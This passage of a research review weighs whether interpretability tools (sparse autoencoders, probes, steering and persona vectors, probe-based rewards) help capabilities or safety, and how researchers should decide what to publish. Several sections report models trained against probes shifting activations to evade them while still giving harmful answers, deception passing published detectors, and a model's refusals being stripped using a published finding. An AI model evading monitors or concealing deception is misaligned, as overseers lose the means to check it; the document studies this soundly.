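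Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concede that some neurons respond to unrelated things. In a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the expert blocks to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions for each token depended mostly on a small share of the neurons.

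inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person trying to understand one prediction would have about twenty times as many neurons to consider.

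A model can also store features outside its neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer, because compression is more necessary there. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs mainly on that running sum, so finding no superposition in neurons would not show that it was absent where they looked.

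### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Chan: a breakthrough could cut computation tenfold | Untested, because no breakthrough of that kind occurred. |
| Hobbhahn and Chan: sparse coding is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight | Half tested. Sparse coding led to small gains, but there has been no fundamental insight to compare it with. |
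| Nanda: understanding superposition is worth the externalities | Probably right so far, mainly because the known costs are small. The practical benefits for safety have also been limited. |
| The commenter: a solution would be harmful on balance | Untested for a full solution. SAEs have not done the harm the commenter feared, and have not brought the large short-term benefits for alignment either. |
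| Charbel-Raphaël: useful interpretability would be too hazardous to publish | Wrong for SAEs, as Charbel-Raphaël later accepted. |

In a review of the 2023 essay, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that SAEs would probably not boost capabilities much even if they became useful. Charbel-Raphaël did not rule out that interpretability could one day lead to a new kind of AI that learns from far less data.

### An incomplete solution or the wrong question?

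SAEs did not solve superposition in the sense that Elhage and colleagues had defined. Researchers cannot list every feature in a model if the SAE misses some of them, and Charbel-Raphaël cited a case in which the reconstruction explained only 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. A model running on that reconstruction would perform very poorly.

In their review, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data built from 128 known features. One type of SAE, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for each input, recovered 98.4 per cent of the features when it kept 20 but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model. The review also reports that SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on randomly initialised networks and trained ones, so a sensible description of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses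 it.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe another obstacle in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When feature directions overlap, some of the connections between features in a network can be mere side effects of the overlap. Olah and colleagues consider these connections a central problem in moving from explaining single answers to understanding a whole model. Anthropic was still working on this problem nearly two years after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

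Another weakness of the 2023 fear is that an engineer can know where a model stores its features without knowing how to store them more efficiently. Elhage and colleagues expected a model with a fixed number of neurons to perform worse without superposition. To save computation, an engineer needs a design that skips inactive parts and still runs efficiently on real chips. Mixture-of-experts models already did this to some extent, without any theory of superposition.

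The neuron experiments suggest that engineers could skip 78.5 per cent of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, and cut the calculations in its MLP layers by a factor of up to 4.7, if they could predict perfectly which neurons each token needs. The experiments didn't reduce the calculations themselves, because they had to calculate every activation before discarding the weak ones. But engineers could look for a way to predict strong activations without knowing what any neuron means, so although a complete list of features might help, it isn't clear that they need one.

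Both explanations are therefore partly right, but the method's shortcomings explain more of what happened. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives on many practical tasks, so engineers had little reason to adopt them, whatever a full solution might have offered. The absence of harm from SAEs is weak evidence that a better method would be harmless. Neuron-based tools could be a better test, because they require no second network and AI agents can already write useful descriptions of what the neurons do.

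## Probes and steering vectors used to train models

Researchers who already know which concept they want to study, such as truth or flattery, can use simpler tools than sparse autoencoders. A probe detects the concept in a model's activations, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers first used both on finished models and later began to train models with them.

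### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a model's activations consist of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. They average (3, 1) when the model reads a true statement and (1, 3) when it reads a false one. A probe can subtract the second number from the first and turn the result into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(h₁ − h₂))]

The difference between the two averages, (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2), can be used as a steering vector. The last row of the table shows half of this vector being added to the activations for a new statement.

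| Activations | h₁ − h₂ | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Average true statement: (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Average false statement: (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| New statement: (1.5, 2.5) | −1 | 0.27 |
| New statement after steering: (2.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.73 |

Steering changes the activations the model uses to compute its next words, but the researcher still has to check whether those words become more truthful.

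The criteria proposed in 2023 treated probes and steering vectors as relatively safe. Hobbhahn and Chan thought probing carried little risk, and Kross, in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (2023), considered research less dangerous if it helps people steer a model. A commenter on Wache's post about H3 knew of only one case in which interpretability had led to a new alignment method, and that method was a form of steering.

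In the same debate, Hobbhahn and Chan warned that companies might train their models against published tools for detecting deception. The models could then pass those tests while remaining deceptive in ways nobody had thought to test, so Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some tests in reserve. They considered this risk much less important than the risk of faster capabilities. Nanda expected interpretability-assisted training to improve capabilities as well as alignment, but warned that it might simply break the interpretability techniques and make a model's failures harder to notice.

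### Steering finished models

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from just one pair of prompts. Their method, called activation addition, took a model's activations on "Love", subtracted its activations on "Hate", and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it continued a new text. The vector changed the model's completion of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that discussed weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

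The effect on toxic language was smaller. In a later version of the paper, steering reduced the toxicity score of OPT, an older model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112 and made its text less fluent. Turner and colleagues also suspected that models have capabilities that prompts fail to bring out, and hoped steering would bring out more of them.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, combined probes with steering. They trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3 per cent of the time. The team then shifted the outputs of the most informative heads while the model was answering:

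new output = old output + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction, σ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the shift. The method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Stronger shifts made the model less helpful, because it could avoid false statements by declining to comment.

This result is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. In LLaMA-7B, probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took this gap as a sign that models can represent truths they don't express, which matters to anyone looking for deception. But chatbot users also want correct answers, and Ren and colleagues later found that TruthfulQA scores correlate closely with general capability.

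### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published persona vectors, developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. These are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and hallucination (stating made-up things as fact). An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait, collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

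Subtracting the vector from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait. The team also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, a method they called preventative steering.

A made-up scale shows why this can work. Suppose a model starts with a sycophancy level of 1 and its training data reward a level of 5. Ordinary training changes the parameters until the model reaches 5. If the researchers add 4 throughout training, the model is already at 5, so training puts little pressure on the parameters to change in that direction. When the researchers remove the extra 4, the model returns to about 1.

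Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, reported that the original experiments had suppressed unwanted traits in this way while largely preserving scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. They then tried a more ordinary task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Learning unfamiliar facts can also make a model more willing to invent things, so they compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level:

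| Model | Accuracy on the new facts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 93 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning, with the vector subtracted while it answers | 37 |
| After preventative steering | 79 |

Subtracting the vector from the finished model also substantially reduced its MMLU score, but preventative steering did not. A company updating a product would find this useful even if it had no interest in alignment.

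A model's safety can change even when its knowledge score stays stable. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three models with different steering strengths. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, but how often the models answered harmful requests changed much more. As the team increased the strength of the hallucination vector from zero to its maximum, the success rate of harmful requests on one test fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0 to 22.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Tang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had weakened the models' refusals and that steering partly restored them.

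The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, results on one safety test improved, but on another, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Hallucination fell much less than in the fact-learning experiment and stayed at 70 per cent or above in all three models. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain part of the gap.

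### Internal features as rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. It works well for mathematics and code, where a program can cheaply check the answer. Checking the facts in a long essay is much more expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to make this cheaper. They work at Goodfire, the interpretability company, and trained Google's Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

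1. One probe marks the factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Another probe scores the retraction or correction, using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false statements than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the last 13 came from the repaired claims themselves. The untrained model achieved roughly half of the reduction when it used the same probes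 and inserted its own corrections, so the 58 per cent figure reflects the whole system more than the training.

The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. None of its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by more than two points.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same responses with web searches would have cost about $344,000, around 90 times as much. The lower cost could matter more to capabilities teams than the reduction in false statements, because a cheap reward could extend reinforcement learning to other tasks that a program can't check. Prasad and colleagues hope to use the method to reduce sycophancy and make code less wordy.

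### Should internal signals be used in training?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for keeping interpretability separate from training, like a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training to check the result. A company that trains a model on interpretability signals loses an independent check on whether the model is aligned or only appears to be. Amodei advised companies to be very hesitant to do this in production, and not to consult the signals too often while adjusting a training run. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions.

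Goodfire made the opposite case in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It says developers currently find out what a model has learned only after training, and it wants to choose what a model learns from each example. If a text solves a sum in the style of a pirate, ordinary training teaches the model both arithmetic and pirate talk. Goodfire would use interpretability to separate the two and keep only the arithmetic. It expects this to improve alignment and let models learn more from fewer examples, which would be a clear capability gain.

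Goodfire accepts that training against a probe in the simplest way teaches a model to evade the probe. It suggests using interpretability tools that take little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for the final test, so that the test remains an independent check. It concedes that tools based on the same assumptions might fail together.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post from the same month, criticises the plan as an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", arguing that optimisation pressure on an interpretability method eventually degrades it. Its author did not know whether Goodfire's way of selecting what a model learns would avoid this problem.

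Nanda argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. He thought internal signals might also help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as behaving well for the right reasons. He had no lie detector he trusted, so he thought it was still unclear whether interpretability even works as a test set.

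A commenter replied that developers need a detector they have not trained against. If they train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check its activations. If they also train on the activations, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that there are different kinds of internal signal, and that one kind of detector may keep working when another fails. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* rejects the straightforward version of such training for language models but supports the wider research programme, partly because human brains seem to do something similar, since people can feel rewarded just by believing that a distant friend is happy.

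### What the experiments found

The risk depends on how training uses the probe. In the simplest version, the training algorithm works backwards through the probe to calculate which change in the activations would improve the probe's score. This gives it a direct way to defeat the probe. Prasad and colleagues blocked that route by having their reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could improve its score only by writing something different.

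*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested training directly against a probe, using models that complied with harmful requests. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations soon shifted to what it classed as harmless, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the answers became much less harmful. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. People had removed the safeguards from one of the models by using a published finding about how models refuse requests, which is a harm that the four questions do not cover.

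Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness in the final models about as well as in the originals. This counts against Nanda's guess that regularly retraining the probe would produce models that are hard to probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had also found that probes could still work after training, at least when the model learned from preferences between answers.

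The invented example shows how an old probe can fail while a new one works. Suppose training adds (3, −3) to all the activations. The averages for true and false statements become (6, −2) and (4, 0). Since h₁ − h₂ is now 8 for the true average and 4 for the false one, the old probe labels both "true". A new probe with its threshold at 6 separates them again. Separation is harder if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) come to mean "true" while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "false", because no weighted sum of the two numbers can then separate true from false, although their product can.

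*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, found both kinds of change in real models, as well as cases in which the concept disappeared from a layer entirely. In most settings, though, a newly trained ordinary probe recovered the concept. The original probe usually stayed reliable if training did not backpropagate through it. For harmfulness, rewards from a frozen copy also gave better results than continuously updated probes.

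These results weaken the claim that training always destroys a detector, but Fel and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Training a new probe also requires labelled examples, which researchers may not have for deception they have not yet discovered.

### Who benefits from a shared tool

A researcher with a new steering method in 2023 had good reasons to publish it. Capabilities teams could already change a model's behaviour with prompts and fine-tuning, so they had no obvious need for it. Secrecy would also have achieved little, because Turner et al. and Li et al. independently developed similar methods, and vision researchers had been adding smiles to generated faces in a similar way since 2016. The experiments used fairly small models, but the main reason for caution was that the methods worked on any transformer whose activations the user could change.

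It was unclear who benefited, because the same publications served both engineers and safety researchers. Both could use the same probe to reduce a model's false statements, for example. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a tool for monitoring and controlling a model's character without retraining. Goodfire names preventative steering among the inspirations for its training research. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) had already presented interpretability as a way to audit models for deception and to debug and edit them.

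Nanda suggests that uses aimed purely at capabilities may do less damage to later safety checks than uses aimed at safety. Training a model to write tidier code is unlikely to affect a deception detector, whereas training it to be honest could change the signals an auditor would want to read. If he is right, a use can be unsafe even when its motive is safety, and an author needs to ask which later check each use would weaken.

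Some parts of a project may be worth publishing even if others are not. A general method for building probes helps both groups, and others will probably find it soon. A finished deception detector, along with the examples used to build it, is more useful as a check if developers have not trained against it. Its creators could publish the method and the measured accuracy but share the detector only with trusted auditors. This would make it harder for other researchers to find the detector's mistakes. It also wouldn't stop the company that owns the detector from training against it, and that company's training team may be the first to want it as a reward.

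## Can researchers answer these questions before they publish?

Publishing a method while keeping a finished detector private requires somebody to judge which parts of a project are dangerous before anyone has used them. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, posted its rules for making such judgements in July 2022.

### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture expected some of its alignment research to reveal ways to make AI more powerful. Its policy defines information as hazardous if it could bring AGI closer. The policy's examples include code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, and even the fact that Conjecture uses a technique somebody else has published, because this could draw attention to the technique. The policy doesn't cover other things a company might want to hide, such as facts that would harm its reputation.

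The policy has three levels of disclosure:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know.
- **Private:** members of certain groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

These levels mostly apply to whole projects, because a few large secrets are easier to keep track of than many small ones. Conjecture accepted that this makes more information secret than necessary.

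Conjecture's policy makes it much easier to make a project secret than public. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the company's "infohazard coordinator", its head Connor Leahy, needs a good reason to refuse. Projects that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress start as secrets by default. Publishing a private project requires agreement from all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it posted the policy, and Wentworth was one of the people it had in mind.

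Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of keeping every secret, and they act independently, the chance that nothing leaks is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that chance is 74 per cent if *p* is 0.99, 21 per cent if *p* is 0.95, and 4 per cent if *p* is 0.9.

Conjecture acknowledged that its policy had drawbacks. Sharing information makes alignment researchers more effective and stops them from duplicating projects. Keeping secrets from friends and colleagues is stressful, and people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to reveal something. Conjecture also said that it is usually unclear in advance which leaks would do serious harm. It planned to write better guidelines for choosing a project's level after trying the policy for some months. The 2022 version specified who decides but gave them little help in telling a dangerous result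 from a harmless one.

### Millidge's critique and Byrnes's reply

In August 2023, Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, published a critique of such secrecy in the alignment community in general. He had supported secrecy when he entered the field, but experience had turned him against it in all but exceptional cases.

Millidge's main objection was that secret ideas get no criticism. Often only an experiment can show whether an idea works, but people who think theirs is dangerous tend not to run one. They may not search the literature properly either, since they don't intend to pursue the idea. Millidge had repeatedly heard of ideas that might "substantially advance capabilities", then found that they had been public for years, with mixed results. Even if an idea doesn't appear in the literature, someone may have tried it without success, because researchers rarely publish their failures.

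Claiming to have a dangerous idea is also an easy way to gain status, because it makes a person look clever and responsible and nobody can check the claim. Conjecture wrote in its policy that access to a secret was not a sign of status, but in Millidge's experience it became one anyway. He warned that leaders could also use secrecy to avoid explaining their decisions. These are one person's observations, and he did not count how many secret ideas turned out to be old or useless.

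Millidge proposed that people should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence for four things:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. It is not already reasonably well known among machine learning researchers.
4. It has no implications for safety, so there is no reason to expect it to help safety and capabilities differently.

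This reverses Conjecture's burden of proof. Conjecture kept a project secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities, while Millidge would discuss it openly unless somebody had shown that it would advance them. His third condition conflicts with Conjecture's rule about techniques that others have already published. His fourth would let researchers share almost any interpretability result, even one that helps engineers far more than safety researchers, because nearly all such results have some relevance to safety.

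Byrnes particularly objected to requiring proof at scale. In another version of his rocket comparison, he likened current AI systems to aeroplanes. The first rocket won't work at all until somebody invents its fuel, but inventing the fuel doesn't make any aeroplane faster. Byrnes thought the most hazardous AI research was being done in theoretical neuroscience, by obscure researchers whose models do nothing very impressive. Each researcher explains a small part of how the brain works, and he thought a full explanation would show how to build transformative AI.

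Byrnes also thought that authors should focus on deciding what to say, to whom and in what context, rather than on whether to call an idea hazardous. Instead of the fourth condition, he preferred his own rule of waiting if capabilities researchers would publish the idea anyway. He did not dispute Millidge's experience but pointed out that Millidge had worked closer to mainstream capabilities research.

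Millidge had seen many false alarms, while Byrnes feared missing a real danger. Stricter conditions prevent more false alarms but miss more dangers, and if harm is heavy-tailed, one miss could outweigh many false alarms. However, Byrnes's argument doesn't help an author recognise the dangerous cases. Until somebody supplies the missing components, an idea that needs them looks just like one that doesn't work. The second condition also has a practical problem, because testing an idea at scale produces the demonstration that would persuade engineers to use it.

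### How often other researchers are close behind

There is more evidence about independent discovery than about the other questions. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once need a special explanation. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again. Merton (1963) listed scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among the many people who had noticed the pattern.

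Examples show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. *How common is independent discovery?*, an article in the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

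The best data come from Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They studied structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require authors to upload each structure to a shared database, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had independently finished the same structure. Of 67,297 projects, about 5 per cent were in such a race and about 3 per cent lost one.

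Scientists greatly overestimated this risk. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine they had just completed a very promising project. On average, the biologists put the chance that another team would publish first at 27 per cent. The true figure was 8 per cent even in the most comparable projects, which were races that reached the top journals. If interpretability researchers make the same mistake, they will too readily assume somebody else is about to publish their result, and will underestimate how much difference their own publication makes.

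The 3 per cent figure covers only the few months between upload and publication, so it can't directly show how long a result would stay undiscovered if its author kept it private. If the chance *s* that somebody else publishes it is the same in every period, the probability that nobody has done so after *n* periods is:

P(still undiscovered) = (1 − *s*)ⁿ

New Things Under the Sun applies a risk of 2 to 3 per cent to each year. But if Hill and Stein's 3 per cent applies to each period of four months, rediscovery is much faster:

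| Assumed chance that somebody else publishes the result | Still undiscovered after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent a year | 98% | 88% | 60% |
| 3 per cent every four months | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 10 per cent a year | 90% | 59% | 12% |

Even the faster rates leave most results undiscovered for five years. These rates may still be too low, because Hill and Stein's main figure leaves out teams that lost before they had uploaded anything. In the part of their data with suitable dates, 1,778 losing projects were at this earlier stage and 979 had already uploaded their structure. Problems in machine learning are also often less clearly defined than those in structural biology, which should make exact duplication rarer, but the experiments can be much quicker.

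Ideas also vary widely around the average. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. New Things Under the Sun concludes that important ideas are likely to have several discoverers if people can see their importance in advance. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to go undiscovered.

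Participants in a forum discussion of Millidge's essay illustrated the difference with two inventions from Bell Labs. The inventors of the transistor worried that a university laboratory would beat them, because several groups were working on the same problem. Claude Shannon's theory of information seemed to have no close competitors, and one participant said this was because few people had realised there was a problem to solve. Another thought somebody else would soon have invented the practical error-correcting codes that followed.

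An author can therefore look for signs that others have already seen the problem. Such signs were clear for sparse autoencoders, since Elhage and colleagues had publicly described the problem a year before two groups published solutions. Other researchers are less likely to make a finding that answers a question nobody has asked, and the consequences of such findings are also the hardest to foresee.

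### Predicting which ideas will work

To judge whether capabilities teams could use a result, an author has to predict whether methods based on it would work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well experts can make a simpler prediction. Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of 45 pairs about language models.

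| Forecaster | Correct answers on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper-search tool | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get half of the pairs right. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time. This is only slightly more than chance, since five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time.

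With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the model beat the expert majority by seven pairs. Wen and colleagues had also chosen a difficult set. On the full set of 1,585 test pairs, which the experts did not judge, the model was right 77 per cent of the time. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, less than an author would normally spend deciding whether to publish.

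The study did not test whether experts can predict how large an improvement will be, whether companies will adopt it, or what new designs it might inspire. These predictions seem harder than choosing between two complete methods, so the results give little reason to trust a confident answer about who will use an interpretability finding.

Capabilities teams might also get better at recognising useful ideas. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance until Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas. It was then right on 63.6 per cent of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes similar training for models with only 8 billion parameters. A company could use one of these to decide which obscure ideas to test, which would further weaken Wentworth's "nobody cares" model.

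### Judging what helps safety

The value of safety research is harder to test, because there is often no benchmark for deciding which of two projects was better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead measured agreement between people. They asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

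| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by guessing, and discussion did not help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly after a discussion. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as misreading the proposal (17 per cent) or not knowing about earlier research (9 per cent). The most common disagreements were about how well techniques would work (23 per cent) and how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21 per cent).

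To make a benchmark for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance.

The 77 per cent figure therefore describes only the clearest cases. It also measures only agreement, and people who agree can all be wrong about which project would do more for safety. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and suspected that both the researchers and the models could do better with more time and resources.

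Neither study asked anyone to decide whether to publish a result, but together they suggest that forecasts of capability will be easier to improve than forecasts of safety. Wen and colleagues could train their model on thousands of experimental results, but nobody has a comparable record of which findings made AI safer. An author comparing the two benefits may therefore get increasingly good estimates of how much a result would advance capabilities, but still have to guess how much it would improve safety.

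### When several groups hold the same result

Mistaken judgements matter more when several groups have the same unpublished result, because the least worried group can publish it whatever the others decide. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, can lead to harmful publication even if the groups are careful and their estimates are right on average.

Suppose five groups agree that publishing a result would bring 10 units of benefit. Each group estimates the harm separately and will publish if its estimate is below 10. The true harm is 12 in the first row below, so nobody should publish, and 8 in the second, so somebody should.

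| True harm | The five estimates | Each group decides alone | The middle estimate decides | All five must agree to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7, 11, 12, 13, 17 | Published (wrong) | Withheld (right) | Withheld (right) |
| 8 | 3, 7, 8, 9, 13 | Published (right) | Published (right) | Withheld (wrong) |

In the first row, four of the five groups correctly decide to withhold the result, but the fifth publishes it anyway. Requiring everyone to agree prevents this but lets the most worried group block a useful publication. Conjecture's policy had this weakness because it required every member of a project to agree before anything became public. The middle estimate is right in both rows because the overestimates and underestimates balance. If all five groups shared the same mistaken assumption, the middle estimate would be wrong too.

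The risk grows with the number of groups. If each has a probability *q* of wrongly deciding that a harmful result is safe, independently of the others, then:

P(somebody publishes) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.2, the risk is 20 per cent for one group and about 67 per cent for five. Conjecture used the same calculation for leaks, with a broken promise in place of a mistaken decision.

The curse makes the question about independent discovery harder to use. Publishing a result seems to change little if several groups probably have it already, but those groups may have kept it private because they think it is dangerous. An author who knew this should be more cautious. The groups may also have found the result too dull to write up, or they may be about to publish it. The author usually can't tell which, so answering the four questions alone is not enough. Contacting the other groups and comparing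 estimates before anyone publishes would help.

### Asking a senior colleague

Asking someone more senior, as Hobbhahn and Chan advise, can correct some of the mistakes that Millidge described. An experienced colleague may know that the idea is ten years old, that three groups have tried it without success, or that another lab is about to publish it. They can also notice that the author has misunderstood a result. Asking one trusted person is much less risky than posting the idea publicly.

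The evidence gives less support for relying on a senior colleague's overall verdict. In Wen and colleagues' study, the expert majority did no better than chance at predicting which methods would work. Neither that study nor TASTE compared senior researchers with junior ones, so seniority might help, but nobody has shown that it does. A senior colleague may also have a financial interest in the decision or share the author's assumptions. Millidge pointed out another problem when discussing groups of trusted insiders, which is that a few people can't review every worrying idea in a growing field.

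Authors will probably learn more by asking colleagues specific questions than by asking whether a result is safe to publish. Colleagues can answer "Has anyone tried this?" and "Who else is working on it?" from what they already know. Answering "How would you use this to make training cheaper?" requires a concrete plan, which the author can examine. If the result still seems risky, the author could have several people write down separate estimates before they discuss it, and give more weight to the median than to the most confident person's estimate. Keeping these estimates and checking them a few years later would also provide the feedback that Millidge found missing.
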